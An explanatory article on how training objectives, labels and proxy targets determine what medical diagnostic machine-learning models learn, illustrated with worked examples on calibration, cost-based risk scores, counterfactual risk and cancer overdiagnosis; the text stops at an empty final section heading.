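# How training objectives and data shape what medical machine-learning systems learn to detect

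## What a diagnostic model is trained to do

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray or blood test results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular condition. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* distinguishes these models from prognostic ones, which estimate the chance that an outcome will develop over a stated period. The distinction is less clear in early detection. For example, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, mention a model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms (ECGs) that show a normal rhythm.

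Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN and DXplain relied on medical knowledge that people encoded by hand, and they proved difficult to maintain and scale (Aldosari, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*). Machine-learning systems learn from examples instead. Developers collect data on past patients, attach an answer to each, and use a computer to search for a formula that reproduces the answers. They don't specify what pneumonia looks like. What the model learns to detect depends on the patients and answers in the data, and on how its mistakes are scored during training.

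### Diagnostic models in use in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for marketing. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of them and cardiovascular medicine, which includes ECG analysis, for 9.5%. The rest include programs that spot polyps during colonoscopy and others that read sleep and brain-wave recordings. China has a similar mix: *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* counts 154 devices, 68.8% of them in radiology. Neither tally measures how much the devices are used. The American total also overstates the number of diagnostic products, since about a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines in which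 AI typically cleans up the image or helps set up the scan.

Hospital surveys are a better guide to models that run on health records. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their conditions would progress. However, the survey defined predictive AI loosely enough to include forecasts of missed appointments, and only about half of the hospitals ASTP approached replied.

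The newest products are built on foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared its software for flagging 14 kinds of urgent finding on abdominal CT scans, 11 of them new and all handled in a single workflow. Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 new findings. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the agency cleared chest X-ray software that is also built on a foundation model. Vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text, are at an earlier stage. Aidoc has one that drafts X-ray reports, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes one from Harrison.ai. Both hold a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed a product's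 path to patients but is not a clearance.

### Training, step by step

Suppose a team wants a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team gathers 100,000 old X-rays, which are the inputs, and labels each one 1 if the patient's record lists pneumonia and 0 if it does not. The label is the recorded value of the target, the quantity the model has to predict.

The model itself is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes the brightness of every pixel and computes one number, the logit *t*. As *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) sets out, a sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into a score *v* between 0 and 1:

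v = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

At the start the parameters are random and the scores are worthless. To improve them, the computer needs a measure of how bad they are, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a patient with label *y* and score *v*, it is

loss = −y ln(v) − (1 − y) ln(1 − v)

Only one of the two terms in the cross-entropy loss is nonzero for any given patient. For a patient labelled 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The computer takes a batch of patients, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many batches until the loss on patients held back from training stops falling, and the team then freezes the parameters.

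In the clinic, the model computes a score for each new X-ray in the same way, and a score at or above a threshold chosen by a person produces an alert. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a woman who has cancer.

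In this standard procedure, developers account for the consequences for patients only when they choose the threshold. Training uses no information about how much harm a missed cancer does, or whether treatment would have helped, unless someone has built it into the labels or the loss.

### What the score estimates

What does a model become if it gets very good at reducing cross-entropy? Take a group of patients whose inputs are identical, and let *p* be the share of them labelled 1. The model cannot tell them apart, so it must give them all the same score *v*. Their average loss is

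L(v) = −p ln(v) − (1 − p) ln(1 − v)

The slope of this curve is −p/v + (1 − p)/(1 − v), which is zero only at v = p. If 80 patients in a group of 1,000 carry the label 1, a score of 0.08 gives an average loss of 0.279. A score of 0.01 gives 0.378, and a score of 0.20 gives 0.334. The best available score is exactly the share of labels. Since the same holds for every possible input, a sufficiently flexible model trained on enough data approaches

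score(x) ≈ P(label = 1 | input = x)

that is, the probability that a patient with these inputs carries the label, in the population that supplied the labels.

*Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) proves this result for models flexible enough to express the true probability. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows how it can fail for less flexible models, using an imagined population with a single measurement per person. Half of the people have label 0 and values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have label 1 and values spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of label 1 is a constant 50%. Logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, slopes through that range and so misstates the risk there even at its lowest possible loss. Large neural networks can fit nearly any function,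 but that has not always been enough to make their probabilities accurate. The paper notes that an earlier generation of image classifiers, fitted tightly to small datasets, gave poor probabilities, while recent networks trained on massive datasets give surprisingly good ones.

Real models only approximate this formula, but it is still the best short account of where training leads, and it refers to images and labels, not to the disease itself. If label 1 means that a radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia, the score approximates the probability that a radiologist at those hospitals would have mentioned it for an image like this one. A larger network and more X-rays of the same kind bring the score closer to that probability, even if the team wanted the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

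### Measuring accuracy

Two of the usual measures of a diagnostic model are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
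| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%, so eleven out of every twelve alerts are false. This happens even when the model works as intended, because the healthy outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, and 10% of the healthy is far more people than 90% of the sick. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure for this task, because a program that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time.

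PPV therefore depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. When Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of whom had cancer, the 10% threshold flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly. Specificity was only 64%, much worse than in the invented example, but PPV was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer.

All of these figures change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.96 would mean that the sick person has the higher score in about 950,000 of them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Van Calster and colleagues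 point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for more extensive surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. If the model gives 500 people a predicted risk of 4%, about 20 of them should have the disease.

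Calculating each of these numbers requires knowing who is really ill. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, the test or judgement that a study takes as the truth. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes studies of test accuracy as comparing a test's results with such a standard. The standard may be a biopsy for a suspected cancer, but for many conditions it is an expert's opinion or a code in a record.

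### Three gaps between the score and the patient

A model can estimate P(label = 1 | input) almost perfectly and still serve patients poorly, because that probability may differ from what they need. This mismatch arises in three places, and each calls for a different remedy.

A breast cancer screening programme exists to prevent deaths, but the target its developers can specify for a model is something like "biopsy-proven cancer within a year". The two diverge when a cancer would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). In other projects the target is a proxy, such as the cost of care in place of illness. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the mismatch is more pervasive than such cases suggest, because decision makers typically want to know about events that did not happen. A doctor deciding whether to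 send a patient home wants to know how the patient would fare there, but the data record how similar patients fared under whatever care they actually received. Tal argues that even perfect records would not close this gap. Developers who overlook it will also overestimate their model's accuracy, because they check its predictions against the recorded outcome instead of the one the doctor wanted to know.

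Even when the target is well chosen, the labels used to train a model are products of testing, coding and documentation. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) write in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that labels "carry the imprint of those processes"; a label that seems to record a lack of disease may instead record a lack of testing. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that a clinician's judgement and the available resources can shape which diagnosis is recorded. Circumstances affect even a label as seemingly objective as intubation. *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients* notes that staffing and local protocols influence the decision to intubate, and that doctors changed their thresholds during pandemic surges because ventilators were scarce. A model trained on data from those surges learns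 about the supply of ventilators as well as patients' lungs.

The accuracy measures cannot reveal this problem if the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 people, only half of the 100 sick people live near a clinic that tests for the disease. Those 50 have a diagnosis on file. The other 50 are just as ill but were never tested, so they are labeled 0. Suppose also that the inputs indicate where people live, and that Model A ranks the 50 diagnosed people above everyone else and the 50 undiagnosed people below everyone who is healthy. Its AUROC is 1.0 when measured against the diagnoses on file, but only 0.5, no better than chance, when measured against the disease itself, because half of the sick people rank above all the healthy people and the other half rank below them.

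Model B ranks all 100 sick people above all 9,900 healthy ones, with the sick in random order, so it detects the disease perfectly. Its AUROC against the file is 0.997, slightly lower than model A's, because it often ranks an undiagnosed patient above a diagnosed one, and each such pair counts as an error. A developer who chooses the higher AUROC would therefore choose model A, which misses half of the sick people. Checking calibration against the file would not reveal the problem either, because a model that assigned 100% to the diagnosed and 0% to everyone else would match the file exactly. These numbers are deliberately extreme, but *TRIAGE* warns that in real evaluations, too, a model may look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias. Telling which model detects the disease better requires information from outside the file, such as results from testing people who had never been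 tested.

The probability in the formula applies to the patients in the training data, who may differ from the patients the model serves. The pneumonia datasets in *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients* came mostly from hospitalised or critically ill patients at large urban centres, and the review finds that models that did well on such data often failed to generalise to settings with a different mix of cases. A model can also rank new patients well but misestimate their risk. ADNEX was built on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In a later test on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its predicted probabilities added up to only about 353 cancers. The actual number was 434, or 23% more.

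Van Calster and colleagues then refitted the relation between ADNEX's scores and the outcomes in the new group. This simple correction moved the predicted risks closer to the observed ones without changing the ranking. A hospital can make the same correction if it has labels it trusts from its own patients.

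## Turning a clinical decision into a prediction target

Recalibration brings a model's scores closer to the labels, so it cannot help when the labels record the wrong quantity. To avoid that problem, a team has to work out what the model should predict before it looks at what the data contain. Suppose a hospital wants to offer some of its patients extra nursing support. The team could go through five steps:

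1. Name the decision: which patients should get a place on the programme?
2. Name the action that follows an alert. Here, a nurse calls the patient and arranges additional appointments.
3. Work out who benefits from the action. These are probably people whose illnesses would get out of control without the extra care but not with it.
4. Name the quantity that would identify those people, which is the difference the programme would make to each patient's health.
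5. Find the nearest thing the team can measure, such as emergency admissions or the cost of care over the next year.

Nobody can record the quantity in step 4, because each patient either joins the programme or does not. Step 5 therefore nearly always involves a compromise, such as predicting early disease in a screening programme. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) also ask whether a specialist, a general practitioner or a laboratory test should supply the labels, and whether the labels should reflect current or past practice.

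### Cost as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex needs. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

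Health systems handled step 4 by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developers used cost to measure need. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average spending the following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia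 across the range of scores.

This happened because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests causes including discrimination, mistrust of the health system, and poverty, which can make it hard to get to appointments even with insurance. A model that predicted spending accurately was bound to give these patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted.

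Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $700 on patients in group B, and offers a place to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $3,500. Group A patients qualify with four conditions ($4,000), but group B patients need five ($3,500) because the hospital spends only $2,800 on those with four. This happens even if the model predicts every patient's spending exactly. Lowering the cut-off to $2,800 would admit group B patients with four conditions, but also group A patients with three.

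To estimate how much the disparity affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile of the score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not choose patients this way, because the simulation used health information that the score was supposed to predict.

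The researchers also trained three new models, identical except for the label, and tested them on the third of the data they had held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
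| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to the number of chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the group included more of the illness and less of the spending. The number of conditions is still a proxy because it includes only diagnosed illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to change the label to an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

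Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### When extra inputs make a model worse

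*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available input can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they assume that useless inputs are harmless.

Suppose, for example, that the invented hospital's patients are split evenly between the two groups at every level of illness. A model given only the number of conditions cannot tell the groups apart, so it predicts the average spending of $850 per condition. Its predictions are wrong for every patient, but they rank patients correctly by how ill they are. If the developers add the patient's postcode, and the postcode reveals the group, the model predicts spending perfectly but ranks a group A patient with four conditions ($4,000) above a group B patient with five ($3,500).

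The general result uses the average squared error. Let Y be the real quantity and Y′ the proxy. Let f be the best prediction of Y′ from the original inputs X, and g the best prediction of Y′ once the developers add an input Z. When both predictions are judged against the real quantity Y,

error of g − error of f = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(g, Y | X)]

Together, the first two terms measure how much Z reduces uncertainty about the proxy. This amount is never negative, and here it adds to the larger model's error. The last term depends on whether, among patients with the same X, the larger model gives higher predictions to those who have more of Y. If it does not, adding Z cannot reduce the error and will usually increase it.

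In the hospital example, we can express need in dollars at the average rate, so every patient with four conditions has a need of $3,400. The smaller model predicts exactly that. The larger one predicts $4,000 or $2,800, so it is off by $600 either way. Its squared error is 360,000, which is also the variance in spending that the postcode explained. The covariance is zero because these patients all have the same need.

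An input can even raise a model's risk scores for people whose true risk is lower. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts future arrests as a proxy for future crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence was more likely to end in an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so adding neighbourhood as an input raises their score. A similar problem could arise with medical spending. Of two patients who spent the same amount last year, the one with easier access to care is probably less ill, but may well spend more next year.

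Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitates the real patient records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 128 inputs describing current health, and the other added demographics and past spending, for a total of 150. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

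More information still generally improves predictions of both the proxy and the real quantity if the two differ only by independent random noise. But developers can check only an input's relation to the proxy in their data, and they usually have to make assumptions about its relation to the real quantity.

### Training on patients' pain

A different label can also reveal illness that the usual measure misses. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* examines a model that Pierson and colleagues (2021) developed to help remedy a disparity in the treatment of knee pain. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation,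 or from damage in the knee that the grade leaves out. A model trained only to reproduce the grade could not help distinguish between these explanations.

Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They added radiologists' grades and other findings as secondary targets to steer the network towards medically meaningful features. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295.

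On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered, since the score from a network trained without any Black patients accounted for much less of the gap.

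Pain has causes outside the knee, so a network trained on pain might learn to predict hardship instead of joint disease. Using only an X-ray as input limits this risk but does not remove it, since the image could contain clues to a patient's race or weight. The researchers found that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race and socioeconomic status, and that it did so better than the grade within each group. They found no evidence that the network relied on body mass index or on flaws in the images. These checks reduce the concern but don't settle it, because the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

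Using a pain score to decide who should have surgery also requires evidence that surgery would relieve the pain. Pierson and colleagues calculated that using their score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement from 11% to 22%, but they had no data on whether surgery would relieve the additional patients' pain. Predicting pain identifies people who are suffering, and only some of them may have a problem that a new joint would fix.

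### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

Tal uses a case from the 1990s to illustrate the gap between recorded outcomes and the ones doctors want to predict. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues were building models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. A second program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

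The team learned from doctors that patients with asthma probably died less often because they received more care, often going straight to intensive care. Asthma itself is not protective. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit would have given these patients low priority and taken away the care that had kept their death rate down.

Some invented figures show how the ranking can reverse:

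| | Share given intensive care | Risk of death with it | Risk of death without it | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

The death rate in the records is an average of the two risks, weighted by the share of patients who received each kind of care. For asthmatics it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A model trained on the records learns this rate, which is the risk under usual care. A doctor who is thinking of withholding intensive care needs the risk without it, which is 20% in this example.

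To decide who should get a scarce bed, the doctor needs to know each patient's risk of dying with and without intensive care. Intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk by 15 percentage points and another patient's by 6. A third patient might have a 60% chance of dying either way, and would gain nothing from the bed despite having the highest risk of the three. Assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, as the care-management programmes did, would put that third patient first.

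Tal calls the mismatch in the pneumonia case "target specification bias" and distinguishes it from the use of a proxy such as cost. Cost and illness are different kinds of thing, and developers can replace one label with the other. In the pneumonia project, the label was already death, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. More data from the same hospital would not have helped, because its doctors would have kept treating asthmatics differently. Tal proposes that doctors and developers state what they want to hold equal between patients, such as treatment, and then investigate how actual care departed from that.

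Statistical methods can estimate the risk under each treatment, but they rely on assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. The main one is that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors sent patients to intensive care because they looked unwell, and nobody recorded that, the estimate will be biased. Some patients of every kind must also have received each treatment.

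The treatment can also change how well the label tracks the outcome. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the example of a patient who stays out of a care programme and has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. In the programme, the same patient might have avoided the heart attack but received a mistaken diagnosis of one. They describe the problem with an equation for each treatment *t*:

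recorded risk = (1 − β_t) × true risk + α_t × (1 − true risk)

Here α_t is the share of people without the outcome whom the records wrongly show as having it, and β_t is the share of people with the outcome whom the records miss. If developers know both error rates, they can solve for the true risk.

Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the care-management data, treating high cost as a sign of high need. Among patients outside the programme, they found that the cost label wrongly flagged 37% of those without high needs (α = 0.37) and missed 39% of those with them (β = 0.39). Among patients in the programme, the rates were 64% and 13%. If 30% of each group truly had high needs, the label would flag 44% of patients outside the programme and 71% of those in it. The researchers attribute the difference to extra spending that resulted from closer supervision. Selection could also account for part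 of it, since the hospital chose patients largely by a score designed to predict cost.

Guerdan and colleagues also built a training method that corrects for both treatment and errors in the records, and tested it on simulated data with known outcomes. In one test, the records missed 40% of the true outcomes among untreated people. A model trained on the records without the correction predicted untreated outcomes with 54% accuracy. The corrected model reached 74% with the true error rates and 69% with estimated ones. Estimating the rates requires outside information, such as a group of patients with biopsy-confirmed disease or a separate study of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed.

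### Available data and the case for proxies

In practice, many teams start at step 5, with a dataset they already have. Kernahan and colleagues looked at ten papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 that described decision-support tools using the free text of health records. They worked out the ideal target from each paper's stated clinical goal and compared it with the target that the developers had used. In three of the ten the two did not match, and each time the available data had determined the choice:

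- One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria. It trained the model on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, because relabelling the referrals would have taken too long.
- Another wanted to find depression that cancer doctors were missing. The patients whose depression the doctors had missed carried the label "no depression".
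- The third wanted to match people with back pain to the best treatment, but the data showed only which treatment doctors had referred them for, with no follow-up on whether it worked.

All three teams acknowledged the problem in their papers but carried on because the data still served other goals, such as speeding up triage or testing whether free text improves predictions. Readers of the abstracts could easily have missed the limitation. The back-pain abstract even included the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments". Ten papers from one area of the field are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are. Kernahan and colleagues also relied on what the developers disclosed, so they may have missed some.

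There is still a good case for using proxies. Insurers record costs for every patient in a standard form, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme partly meant to save money, and that sicker people generally cost more. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs in their cost-trained model had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. Sometimes only a proxy is available. A dataset of the best treatments for back pain would require years of follow-up, and until it exists, a tool that only copies doctors' referrals might save some time.

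Tal argues that some gap between the label and the quantity of interest is normal in any kind of measurement. Manufacturers calibrate a kitchen scale against a metal weight rather than the physical constants that define the kilogram. This works because the relation between the weight and the definition is stable and well understood. But the model's users did not understand the relation between medical costs and illness well, and that relation differed between Black and White patients.

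When developers have to train on a proxy, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest also measuring the real quantity in a smaller group of patients. The group may be too small to train a model, but developers can use it to test how well a model trained on the proxy performs and which inputs make it worse. For the ear, nose and throat tool, specialists might re-triage a few hundred old referrals under the official criteria.

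## What a model is rewarded for when the target is early disease

Cancer screening models look for disease in people who feel well. The label they learn from usually records whether a biopsy found cancer, or whether the patient received a cancer diagnosis within some period, such as five years.

Finding a cancer early spares a patient harm only if three things are true:

1. The lesion is cancer when a pathologist looks at it under a microscope.
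2. It would have caused symptoms or death before the patient died of something else.
3. Treating it now works better than treating it once symptoms appear.

The targets "cancer present" and "cancer within five years" both include lesions that will never do any harm. The label for "cancer within five years" becomes 1 whenever anyone diagnoses a cancer in that period, and in a screened population the diagnosis may come from another scan of someone who still feels well. With either target, training rewards a model as much for finding harmless lesions as for finding deadly ones.

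### A worked example with ten lesions

Suppose ten women each have a lesion that a pathologist would call cancer. Four of the lesions are progressive, meaning that they would go on to cause symptoms or death without treatment. The other six would not. Two models read the women's scans:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions flagged | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Progressive lesions flagged | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
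| Harmless lesions flagged | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Sensitivity against the label "cancer" | 90% | 50% |
| Sensitivity for progressive disease | 75% | 100% |

A developer who compares the models on sensitivity to cancer will choose model A, which misses a dangerous tumour and leads to unnecessary treatment for six women. Training also favours model A. If each model gives a score of 0.9 to the lesions it flags and 0.1 to the others, the total cross-entropy loss over the ten lesions is 3.3 for model A and 12.0 for model B. If the labels marked only the progressive lesions as 1, the loss would be 16.4 for model A and 3.3 for model B.

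Model B is possible only if progressive and harmless lesions look different on a scan. If they look identical, a model trained on the better label can do no better than give all ten a score of 0.4. Changing the target helps only to the extent that the inputs contain information about whether a lesion will progress.

### Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Doctors had trouble judging early detection long before machine learning, because three effects make it look better than it is.

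Lead time is the gap between the date when screening finds a disease and the later date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis at 67 and would kill him at 70. If a scan finds the cancer at 63 but treatment doesn't delay his death, he survives for seven years after diagnosis instead of three. If every patient were like him, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer.

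Length-biased sampling means that screening finds slow disease more often than fast disease. Suppose that in one town, ten fast-growing and ten slow-growing cancers become visible on scans each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after five. On any given day, about 10 fast and 50 slow cancers are detectable, so a single day of screening would find 60 cancers, 83% of them slow, although only half of new cancers are slow. Patients diagnosed through screening will seem to do well partly because their disease was milder from the start. A model trained on those 60 cancers would also learn from five slow cancers for every fast one.

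Overdiagnosis occurs when the lead time is longer than the patient's remaining life. Suppose that without screening, doctors would diagnose 20 cancers in a group of people over their lifetimes, and five of the patients would die of them. With screening, doctors diagnose 25 and five patients still die. The death rate among diagnosed patients has fallen from 25% to 20%, but screening has saved nobody, and five people have been treated for cancers that would never have troubled them. An accuracy study would count all five as true positives, because the pathologist correctly identified the lesions as cancer.

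The same lesion can be an overdiagnosis in one patient and not in another, so a label that describes only the tumour can't capture overdiagnosis. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* uses data from CAP, a randomised trial that offered men a single PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Fifteen years later, the screening group's excess of diagnosed cancers was still shrinking, as men in the comparison group were diagnosed with cancers that screening would have found earlier. When screening finds a cancer this many years early, an older man is quite likely to die of something else before it would otherwise have been diagnosed, so overdiagnosis rises substantially with age at detection.

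### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In South Korea, detection of thyroid cancer rose far faster than any benefit from it. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* (Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues, 2020) describes how an inexpensive and sensitive test became popular there, and the detection rate rose roughly tenfold over a decade. Despite the popularity of the test, an ultrasound scan of the neck, deaths from thyroid cancer hardly changed.

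If thyroid cancer was no more common than before, about nine in ten of the cancers in the later records were ones doctors would not have found at that point without the scans. A model trained to recognise thyroid cancer from those records would learn mostly from these cases, and its sensitivity would mostly measure how well it detected similar cases.

### Adamson and Welch's argument

In 2019 Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who studies screening, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would inherit this problem (Healthcare IT News quotes their reasoning at length). Doctors and patients care whether a tumour will spread, cause symptoms and kill if nobody treats it. A pathologist sees the tissue at one moment and uses the look of the cells and their surroundings, along with biomarkers, to decide whether it is cancer. For early cancers, these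 features don't reliably show which tumours would have progressed, and once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out. Adamson and Welch therefore expected models trained on pathologists' diagnoses to be more consistent than humans, but not necessarily better at telling which tumours matter.

They also expected cheap, fast diagnosis to increase overdiagnosis by leading doctors to examine more people and tissue samples. Their Miami Herald article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, applies the argument to a Google Health system that learned from tens of thousands of mammograms with biopsy-based labels. Such a system will find subtler abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies. Pathologists will then have to judge smaller and more ambiguous specimens, and will call some of them cancer.

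The claim about labels is hard to dispute, since a model's score can at best approximate the probability of the label it was trained on. The claim about volume depends on how hospitals behave. A hospital could set the alert threshold to keep the number of biopsies the same, and the effect on overdiagnosis would then depend on which lesions the model ranked highest.

Adamson and Welch proposed having a diverse panel of pathologists examine every biopsy and training models on three labels: everyone agrees that it is cancer, everyone agrees that it is not, or the panel disagrees. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that lesions of uncertain significance might then receive more conservative treatment. The third label would stop a model from learning false certainty about borderline cases. But disagreement measures only how ambiguous a lesion looks.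 A panel could agree that all ten lesions in the earlier example were cancer, even though six of them were harmless.

Katz, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, instead label skin lesions by the treatment each calls for. They use five classes, ranging from no further treatment to surgery with a wide margin, so that differences in terminology matter less. Nine pathologists tried the scheme on 217 lesions that doctors had removed on suspicion of melanoma. They agreed well on the benign class, but only 50.8% of ratings matched the majority for the low-risk class just above it. These labels are closer to the decision a doctor has to make, but the study compared pathologists with one another and did not follow patients, so it can't show whether the classes separate harmful lesions from harmless ones any better.

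Pedersen and colleagues would rather use AI for prognosis. A more optimistic reply is that AI can reduce the harms of screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which AI-assisted reading maintained or improved cancer detection while recalling fewer women for further tests. Fewer false positives would be a real benefit, as false-positive mammograms cost the United States about $2.8 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion for overdiagnosis. But this does not answer Adamson and Welch, because a model trained to avoid false positives, which are labelled 0, is still trained to detect overdiagnosed cancers, which are labelled 1.

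### The size of the problem in breast screening

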